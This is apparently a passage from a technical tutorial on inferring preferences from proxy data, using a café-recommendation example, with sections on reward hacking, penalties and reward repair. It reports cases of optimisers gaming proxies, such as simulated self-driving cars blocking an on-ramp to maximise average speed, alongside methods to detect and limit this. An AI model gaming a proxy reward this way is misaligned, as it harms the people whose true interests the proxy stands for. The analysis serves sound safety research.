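The planner can then hold back some direct data and test three models on it: one trained on the proxy data alone, one on the direct data alone, and one on both with an adapter. If the combined model does no better than the direct-only model, the proxy isn't helping. If the combined model does better at first but stops improving as direct data accumulate, and the direct-only model overtakes it, the proxy has probably missed a distinction. The held-back data must include the situations in which the program will act, because a model can score well on average and still fail on evenings with friends.

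Proxy data alone can't establish most of these assumptions. A model in which clicking "See less often" means the user valued the post would fit the log equally well, with value and lack of value swapped throughout. The log also can't confirm that two actions are independent given value, though it can refute this if it implies an impossible probability. Shared level sets, image inclusion and Lipschitz continuity all relate the proxy to the person's own policy, so testing them takes observations of both. Only part of the low-dimensional condition can be tested with proxy data. A planner can increase D until the model of the student stops improving, but needs the expert's answers to check whether the same few numbers can describe those answers too.

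## Acting on preferences inferred from proxies

A proxy that passes the tests above predicts a person's preferences in situations like those in the data. But a program that acts on the proxy looks for the options with the highest scores, and an option can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. The program finds more of these errors as it searches harder.

### How selection finds errors

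Suppose an app scores possible evenings out for the café-goer. Each score is the evening's true value to them plus an independent error. The true value and the error each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the correlation between score and true value is 0.71.

If values and errors both follow normal distributions and half the variation in scores comes from true value, an evening's expected value is half its score, with both measured from the average. An evening that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. The app's high scores are therefore too high, but a higher score still means a better evening on average. If the app picks the top scorer out of 1,000 evenings, that evening will score about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3, while the best of the 1,000 will be worth about 3.2.

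Now suppose the errors are usually smaller but occasionally huge, for example because a café has bought fake reviews. The table uses a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1).

| Score above average | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
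| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the expected value peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls towards zero. Huge errors are more common than huge values, so an extreme score almost certainly comes from a huge error. This fall would be hard to foresee from past data, because the correlation is 0.71 in both cases, fewer than 1% of evenings score above 4, and at a score of 2 the heavy-tailed proxy looks better.

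Even with normal errors, a test on ordinary evenings overstates the proxy's accuracy on the high-scoring evenings where the app will use it. The correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.52 among the top-scoring half of evenings and to 0.30 among the top 1%, because the scores in those groups vary less while the errors vary just as much.

### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether any proxy can be safe no matter how a program optimises it. They call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. A proxy is therefore hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

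In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value and gives 1 for each room never reverses the owner's ranking if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It does if the kitchen is worth 3, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) higher than the kitchen alone.

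These safe cases depend on the robot having a short list of definite choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a program may also choose at random, with any probabilities it likes, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. (They set aside the case in which the person doesn't care what happens.)

The café example shows why. Suppose the near café is worth 2, the far one 1 and staying in 0, and a proxy gives 1 for the near café and 0 for anything else. The proxy never reverses the true order of these three options. But it gives a higher score to going to the near café on 10% of evenings and staying in on the rest (0.1) than to always going to the far café (0), even though the first is worth 0.2 and the second is worth 1.

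Even among policies that score close to the maximum, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Going near on 95% of evenings and staying in on 5% scores 0.95 and is worth 1.90. Going near on 94% and far on 6% scores 0.94 and is worth 1.94. Choosing the first policy instead of the second loses the person only 0.04.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which lead to different behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant. This covers the set of all policies that pick one definite action in each situation, since a finite environment has only finitely many of them. However, the theorem doesn't show that the proxy a planner has is unhackable, and checking that would require knowing the true reward.

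Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned by IRL and similar methods are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. They also say their definition is arguably too strict, since it treats a loss of 0.04 the same as a disaster and counts reversals that a program might never find. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't establish how much damage a given proxy will do.

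Optimising a proxy that omits some of the features a person cares about can make the true reward arbitrarily low. According to Skalse and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved this for cases where each extra unit of a feature adds less value than the last one did and requires giving up more of the other features.

For example, suppose a café has 10 staff hours a day to divide between coffee and cleaning, and its value to a customer is ln(coffee hours) + ln(cleaning hours). An even split gives a value of 3.2. A program given only coffee ratings moves hours from cleaning to coffee. The value drops to 2.2 with 9 hours of coffee and 1 of cleaning, and to about 0 with 9.9 and 0.1. It keeps falling without limit as cleaning hours approach zero. If every café in the past data was reasonably clean, coffee ratings would have predicted the customer's choices well.

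### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose proxies that work for the behaviour they have in mind. In their traffic example, a designer wants a few self-driving cars to shorten everyone's journeys and uses average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But when a program maximises average speed, the self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while the cars queued on the ramp wait indefinitely.

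The paper therefore requires only a positive correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. Small reversals don't count as reward hacking under this definition, as long as the person ends up no worse off than under the reference policy.

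Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any new policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the rewards under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy produces it divided by how often the reference policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If the new policy keeps only a tenth of the reference policy's behaviour, in the same proportions, the ratio is 10 for everything it does and χ² is 9.

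The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. The remainder averages zero under the reference policy. Under a new policy its average can be positive, but never more than √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

While optimising the proxy, a program can subtract a penalty derived from the formula, equal to √χ² multiplied by √(1 − r²) and by the proxy's standard deviation. A better proxy has a smaller penalty. If the program finds a policy that makes the right-hand side of the formula positive, the true reward has gone up, but such a policy may not exist.

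Developers who train language models on human comparisons already penalise departures from a reference model, but they measure them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for χ² because it penalises rare behaviour much more severely. They also compare how often each situation arises, not only what the program does in it. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy when compared action by action, but the patient's glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

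The table shows the true reward in four of the five test environments (higher is better). For the language model, a larger reward model substituted for the true reward, and penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations and actions together.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
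| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising it without a penalty did serious harm. The χ² penalty prevented this, though its advantage over KL for the language model is smaller than the variation between runs. The program closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in diabetes treatment but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, since a program that has to stay close to a mediocre policy can't become much better than it. These results use the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which would be harder to pick without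 access to the true reward.

### Engagement on social networks

Recommender systems provide evidence from real users. The anchor method uses people's behavior to estimate which posts they value, but many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, shares and likes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets it selected with a baseline that showed the newest tweets first, and asked users about them. They preregistered the audit, committing to their analysis in advance.

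The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also said they did not prefer the political tweets it selected to those they would have seen without ranking. This result covers only one platform's ranking of political tweets, so it doesn't show that engagement is useless as a signal.

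A program that selects for a proxy also changes the data it learns from next. A later study of the same network, now called X, offers a possible example. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that the feed amplifies engaging content that conflicts with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. The proposed explanation is that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and the algorithm responds to the replies by showing them more such posts. According to the paper, this mechanism still needs a causal test.

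In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) use a mathematical model to estimate how much value to users engagement metrics can miss. On each visit, a platform recommends two items and the user picks one or neither, following the Boltzmann rule with a beta of 1. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to the rest, and picking neither is worth 0. If p is 1%, niche items are worth 99 to their fans.

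Engagement here means the user picks something. Users shown two popular items do so 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this to 76% for most users and can raise it to at most 100% for fans. When p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement therefore never recommends niche items, so the platform never learns who the fans are.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that shows one item of each kind at first, and stops showing niche items once the user's choices suggest they aren't a fan. For a platform that cares only about the current visit, switching to this policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' average utility by 29%. If each future visit counts 99% as much as the one before, the switch lowers engagement by only 0.12% and raises utility by 53%. The second loss is so small because most users who aren't fans reveal this on the first visit.

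The size of these gains depends on the assumption that a few people value niche items enormously. In simulations with other distributions, the two goals conflicted only when few users liked niche items. More generally, engagement data show whether someone chose an item but not how much they valued it. A platform can learn part of this by adding a little variety to what it shows.

Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users say they want reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may also have increased posts that agree with users' existing views. They recommend balancing engagement and stated preferences. But survey answers are proxies too, and a platform that searches millions of posts for the best predicted answer will also select for errors in those answers.

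### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

A penalty limits how far the program goes but leaves the proxy's errors in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the proxy instead, with direct comparisons of what the program does when it optimises it. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the proxy.
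2. Record several trajectories from this policy and the same number from a reference policy.
3. Ask someone which they prefer in every pair made up of one trajectory from each policy.
4. Fit a correction to the original proxy so that the corrected version predicts all the answers collected so far.

Many corrections would fit the answers, so the method favours some over others. Where the original proxy ranks a pair correctly, the method leaves the scores alone if it can. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the score of the rejected trajectory over raising the score of the preferred one. This makes most sense if the proxy is optimistic, meaning it never scores anything below its true reward.

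One of their proofs can be illustrated with a café app. Suppose the app ranks 100 cafés and its only serious mistake is putting a terrible one first, above the best one. The reference policy always picks a decent café further down the list. The person prefers the decent café to the terrible one, so the method moves the terrible one below it, and the app now recommends the best café after a single question. If the questions compared random pairs, it would take 50 on average to reach one that included the terrible café. But the method can stop too early if the app's second choice is better than the reference café without being the best, because the person's answers will then agree with the app's ranking and prompt no further correction.

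Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations and on a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for diabetes and 6,241 for the pandemic. After two rounds, it did substantially better than every alternative except in the traffic simulation, where it matched a method that learns the reward from scratch. In the tomato grid, two rounds used 722 comparisons. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch still favored simply entering a square with a tomato, so the robot stayed at one tomato instead of watering them all.

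The number of comparisons saved therefore varies, and the totals are still large. Two rounds of the pandemic simulation require 12,482 answers, which would take 35 hours at 10 seconds each. A person would need longer than 10 seconds to compare two simulated pandemics. A program supplied all the answers, using the true reward and the Boltzmann formula. The results got worse when the researchers made the answers noisier, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

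The optimism assumption failed in the diabetes simulation because the proxy penalises good treatment for its cost, but the method still beat the alternatives. The researchers also broke the assumption deliberately, for instance by giving the robot a negative score for watering three of the nine tomatoes. The method then needed more comparisons but eventually came close to the best possible result. In the same grid, it could not correct a proxy with random scores, so it needs a proxy that contains some information about what the person wants.

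Unlike the χ² penalty, the repair doesn't require a good reference policy, and a random policy worked about as well. But the repaired proxy isn't safe to optimise without limit. In the diabetes simulation, a policy eventually got worse when trained on it for much longer than during the repair.

### How accurate the proxy must be

The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues yields a rule for planners. Suppose the proxy's scores on past behaviour follow a normal distribution, and the program keeps to the top-scoring share of that behaviour. The table gives the lowest correlation at which the guarantee rules out a loss.

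| What the program keeps to | √χ² | Proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of past behaviour | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Top fifth | 2 | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| Top tenth | 3 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 9.9 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.37 | 0.994 |
| Behaviour absent from the data | Infinite | Any | None is enough |

The further a program will depart from the behaviour in the data, the closer the correlation must be to 1, and for entirely new behaviour no past correlation is enough. At any correlation below the one in the table, some pattern of errors fits the past data but would leave the person worse off. A planner who knows more about the errors can depart further at the same correlation. If the errors are independent and normal, for example, the proxy with a correlation of 0.71 remains useful even for the top 0.1%. But justifying that assumption requires evidence about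 the highest scores, where past data are thinnest, and a wrong behavioural model can produce large errors that depend on the options themselves.

Nobody observes the true reward, so the planner has to estimate its correlation with the proxy from direct data, and should do so separately for the options the program is likely to choose. An app can use a rough proxy if it only suggests the café-goer's better-liked half of evenings slightly more often. Before sending them somewhere they have never been, it should ask them to compare a few such places with the near café.

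## Dividing the budget and deciding when to stop collecting

Direct data reveal a proxy's errors, but collecting them takes the person's time. A planner has to decide how much of that time to use, which observations to collect, and when to stop.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few direct ones

Suppose a researcher for a city guide wants to know how much better visitors find the near café than the far one, averaged over all their evenings. The researcher can interview a visitor about an evening and get a considered rating of the difference, which is a direct label. A program can also predict that rating from the visitor's clicks. This prediction is a proxy label and costs almost nothing. The average of 10,000 predictions is precise but contains any error they share, while the average of 100 interview ratings is free of that error but imprecise.

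Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label. They average the predictions over N evenings without interviews, then subtract the predictions' average error, which they measure on the n evenings with interviews:

estimate = mean of N predictions − mean of (prediction − direct label) over n evenings

variance = (variance of the predictions) / N + (variance of their errors) / n

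Suppose the direct ratings have a variance of 1, the predictions a variance of 0.75 and the errors a variance of 0.25. With n = 100 interviews and N = 10,000 predictions, the variance of the estimate is 0.000075 + 0.0025, or about 0.0026. The interviews alone would give a variance of 0.01. Adding the predictions therefore gives the same precision as about 388 interviews alone, and the 95% confidence interval shrinks from ±0.20 to ±0.10.

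Almost all the remaining variance comes from prediction errors, so a million predictions would hardly improve on 10,000. With any number of predictions, an interview is worth at most four interviews without them, because the total variance is four times the error variance.

The method doesn't require the proxy to be accurate or to meet the conditions for an adapter, but the interviewed evenings must come from the same distribution as the rest. If visitors agree to interviews only when they are alone, the correction removes the error for solitary evenings and may leave a different error for evenings with friends. The program must also be trained on data other than the interviewed evenings, because its errors on its own training examples would look too small.

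An average contains much less information than a reward function, but the same approach also works for the coefficients of a logistic regression. When there are two options and the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Boltzmann formula is a logistic regression, so an observer can use this approach to correct each feature's weight.

### Poor proxies and the number of direct labels

A poor proxy can make the estimate worse. Suppose the predictions vary as much as the ratings but have a correlation of only 0.3 with them. The errors then have a variance of 1.4, and the estimate has a variance of 0.0141, compared with 0.01 from the interviews alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, which the observer estimates from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For an average,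 the best weight is

λ = covariance of prediction and label / (variance of predictions × (1 + n/N))

Here λ is about 0.3 and the variance is 0.0091, so the predictions help slightly instead of hurting.

A planner can also start with a target precision and calculate how many interviews it requires. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this when N is given. In the first example, reaching a standard error of 0.05 requires 103 interviews with the predictions and 400 without them. A planner who counted each prediction as an interview would wrongly conclude that no interviews were needed.

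### How prices change the split

So far the predictions have been nearly free. When they cost something, the planner has to choose both how many to buy and what share of the evenings to label directly. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share for an observer who buys a proxy label for every item:

share = √( (proxy price / direct price) × error / (total variance − error) )

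"Error" here is the mean squared difference between the proxy and the direct label. The table applies the formula to a total variance of 1 and an error of 0.25. The last column compares the cost with that of reaching the same precision with direct labels alone.

| Price of a proxy label, as a share of a direct one | Share of items to label directly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.8% | 28% |
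| 1/100 | 5.8% | 34% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 60% |
| 1/3 | 33% | 100% |

Above a third of the direct price, this proxy isn't worth buying, even though it accounts for three-quarters of the variance.

The observer can save more by collecting direct labels where the proxy is most likely to be wrong. The best rule makes the probability of a direct label proportional to the proxy's typical error on that item, and labels every item whose typical error exceeds a threshold. To keep the estimate unbiased, the observer divides each correction by the probability of choosing that item. An observer who picks evenings by instinct can't do this, because nobody knows the probabilities.

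Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between language models' answers, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The rule needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 0.05. But the expensive rater in this test was itself a language model, and the rule's settings came from comparisons between other models. When the researchers had no settings to reuse, they estimated them by labelling the first 200 items directly, which is more than many studies of one person can collect. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, labelling a fixed random share of the items did nearly as well as the more elaborate rule.

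*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides a fixed budget between two kinds of human answer, direct labels and preference judgements. It uses a small labelled sample to choose each item's probabilities of receiving a label or a preference judgement, so as to minimise the variance of the final estimate.

### Choosing the next observation

When the aim is to learn a reward function, the best next observation is usually one whose result is hard to predict. If the person prefers the near café by 3 units, they go there on 95% of evenings, and measuring the preference to within 0.2 units takes about 553 evenings. If the far café offers a discount that the observer knows is worth 3 units to the person, they are equally likely to choose either café, and the same precision takes 100 evenings.

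Active IRL automates this choice. Villin and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Lindner, Krause and Ramponi that uses confidence sets over the feasible reward functions to guide exploration. In these terms, another observation is useful if it could rule out some of the reward functions that still fit the data.

Villin and colleagues choose among environments instead. For each environment, they calculate how much the best behaviour would change if each combination of reward weights changed. They then request a demonstration in the environment that would add the most to the information from earlier demonstrations. The calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so their main method first cycles through all the environments.

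They tested this on sets of 100 mazes with three goals of unknown value. Active selection from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The rule often picked mazes where no goal could be reached, because the simulated expert's aimless wandering there showed that no ordinary square was better than another. Similarly, an evening when both cafés are shut would show which walk the person prefers for its own sake.

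The benefit of choosing between environments depends on how much they differ. When every environment revealed the same information, choosing between them did not help. When they differed irregularly, choosing between them produced a reward that, after 100 demonstrations, had a worst loss of 0.126 across 1,000 new environments, compared with 0.196 for cycling through the environments and 0.244 for staying in one. The expert in these tests was a program with a known beta, so the benefit might be smaller with a real person.

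### Letting the person choose what to show

The person often knows better than the observer which evenings are unusual. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that could teach a task. Each action of a perfectly rational teacher rules out some combinations of reward weights. They list everything the teacher's complete policy would rule out, then repeatedly pick the demonstration that rules out the most remaining items. This greedy method approximately solves the set cover problem.

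In their example, a grid has white squares and one grey square, and the teacher dislikes grey. If the shortest path from the starting square happens to avoid the grey square, the demonstration doesn't rule out that the two colours are equally bad. A demonstration starting in the top right corner is as informative as the whole policy, because the teacher takes a detour to avoid the grey square.

For example, suppose the café-goer prefers the near café when alone, the far one with a friend, and the near one with the friend when it rains. If they always chose the café they preferred, three evenings, one of each kind, would reveal these preferences. But if the friend comes once in 30 evenings and it rains on a third of those visits, the observer would wait 90 evenings on average for a rainy evening with the friend. If the café-goer sometimes chose the worse option, the observer would need to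 see each kind of evening several times.

The smallest teaching set also gives a lower bound on how many questions an active method must ask, because the teacher already knows the person's preferences. But Brown and Niekum's algorithm requires the complete reward function, so it can't plan data collection for someone whose preferences are unknown. A practical alternative is to ask the person to show or describe evenings when they would do something different from usual.

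### Deciding that the data are enough

The worst-case formulas for sample size are too pessimistic to tell an observer when to stop. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the data already collected to bound how much worse the learned policy may be than the best one:

1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior distribution that Bayesian IRL produces.
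2. For each one, calculate how much the learned policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward function.
3. Sort the losses and take one near the top, such as the 95th percentile, moving slightly higher to allow for the limited number of draws.

In tests on 200 simulated grids, with reward weights whose absolute values added up to 1, the bound was 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The true loss was within the bound 98% of the time. An older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The two bounds aren't quite comparable, because the older one covers every possible reward function, while the newer one relies on the prior and the Boltzmann formula to set aside unlikely ones.

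*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) turns this bound into a stopping rule. It divides the loss by the gap in expected return between the best policy and a random one, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. The program stops requesting demonstrations once this figure is below a chosen limit with, say, 95% confidence.

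Two common stopping rules did worse than this one. Stopping when the learned policy no longer changes was much less accurate, because several demonstrations in a row may repeat the same information. Stopping when the policy predicts a set of held-back demonstrations was about as accurate but needed more data. Letting the program request demonstrations where its possible loss was greatest reduced the share of situations it needed demonstrations for by about 13%.

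Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people to teach a program in a grid and a driving task, with a limit of 0.3.

| Stopping rule | Situations shown, grid | Rating out of 5, grid | Situations shown, driving | Rating out of 5, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the loss | 22% | 4.3 | 25% | 4.2 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.5 | 69% | 3.0 |
| Predicts held-back demonstrations | 64% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.0 |

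The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, who picked situations at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative examples, which would support Brown and Niekum's approach. The participants taught a reward function they had received or made up for the study, so the results don't show how well the rule works for preferences that people have never written down.

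### How a wrong model passes the test

In the café example, recommending the wrong café scores 2 on this scale and recommending the right one scores 0, so meeting a limit of 0.3 means being 95% sure which café the person prefers. With the two candidates "prefers near by 1" and "prefers far by 1", the observer is that sure once one café leads by three choices. This takes about six evenings on average, and if the model is correct, the conclusion is wrong less than 5% of the time.

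In the earlier case of the online post, the person prefers the near café by 1 but goes there on only 37% of evenings. An observer who doesn't know about the post still stops after about eight evenings, and 84% of the time wrongly concludes that the person prefers the far café. Requiring a lead of five choices, which corresponds to 99% certainty under the model, raises the chance of this mistake to 94%.

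Trinh and colleagues found their rule fairly robust to noise, with few false stops until about 20% of demonstrations were suboptimal. A one-sided error, such as the hidden belief, is more harmful than noise. Overestimating the person's reliability can also make the test pass when it shouldn't. When simulated demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* were accurate for an assumed beta between 1 and 10, but often understated the true loss when beta was set to 50. An observer should therefore repeat the test with lower values of beta and keep collecting demonstrations if it fails.

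That precaution won't reveal the missed posts, and nor will holding back a random sample of evenings, because a preference for the far café can fit those evenings just as well. Three other checks have a better chance:

- **Held-out contexts.** The observer keeps back evenings on which something relevant was different, or creates some. For example, they can text the person on randomly chosen evenings that both cafés are open. If the person already knew, the text should change nothing. Here, near choices rise from 37% to 73%, and 20 evenings of each kind would typically show a difference of 2.5 standard errors.
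- **A second kind of signal.** The observer asks which café the person would choose if both were open. The answers point to the near café, contradicting the record. The second signal must not share the first one's fault. Clicks on the café's menu would be no use, since the person doesn't look at the menu of a café they think is shut.
- **Asking the person.** The observer tells them, "You seem to prefer the far café", and asks why. This takes a minute, and the likely reply is that they thought the near one was closed.

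### The café budget from start to finish

Suppose a program will recommend a café each evening for the next year, and the person can spare six hours to help set it up. The near café will soon raise its prices, which the person would dislike by 0.5 units, and will later close for a month. The program has to determine whether the near café's advantage exceeds 0.5 units, which café the person prefers with a friend, and which walk they prefer during the closure.

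In this example, the near café is better by 1 on ordinary evenings, the far café is better by 1 with the friend, and the river walk is better by 1 than the street. The neighbours also prefer the near café by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Beta is 1, but the observer has to estimate it.

| Step | Amount | Person's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a full record of circumstances | 14 evenings | 70 minutes | The observer learns about the missed posts, and from then on texts the opening hours every evening |
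| Choices between known savings | 60 questions | 10 minutes | Beta to within 0.2 |
| Neighbours' choices | None from the person | None | A starting estimate |
| Ordinary evenings with a short record | 48 evenings | 48 minutes | The near café's advantage to within 0.3 |
| Questions about evenings with the friend | 40 questions | 7 minutes | The far café leads by 2.8 standard errors |
| Questions about the two walks | 40 questions | 7 minutes | The river leads by 2.8 standard errors |
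| Considered ratings of randomly chosen evenings | 20 of the 62 evenings | 100 minutes | The average advantage the person endorses, to within 0.16 |
| Conversation about the conclusions | One | 30 minutes | Corrections from the person |

The observer analyses the ratings with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. If the program predicts as well as it did in the first example, adding its predictions for the other 42 evenings makes the 20 ratings about as informative as 41 ratings alone. If the ratings and the choices favour different cafés, the observer has to ask the person whether the program should follow the ratings or the choices.

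Every week, the observer runs the stopping test on the hardest decision, whether to keep recommending the near café after the price rise. After 48 ordinary evenings, the estimated advantage is typically 1 with a standard error of 0.30, so the probability that the true advantage exceeds 0.5 is 95%. The total time so far is about four and a half hours over nine weeks.

The observer then repeats the test without the neighbours, and the probability falls to 90%. Stopping now would mean assuming that the person resembles the neighbours, which they may not. Without that assumption, passing the test takes about 97 ordinary evenings. This adds seven weeks to the collection period and 49 minutes to the time used, which still fits within the six hours. The observer also checks the answers about the friend against the three or four real evenings with the friend in that time. That few evenings can reveal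 only a large error, so the program should keep asking on evenings with the friend for a while.

The observer stops collecting data once the test passes and the person agrees with the conclusions. After the price rise, the model predicts that the person will choose the near café on 62% of the ordinary evenings when the program leaves the choice to them. If they go there on 13 or fewer of the first 30 such evenings, the observer should start collecting again.
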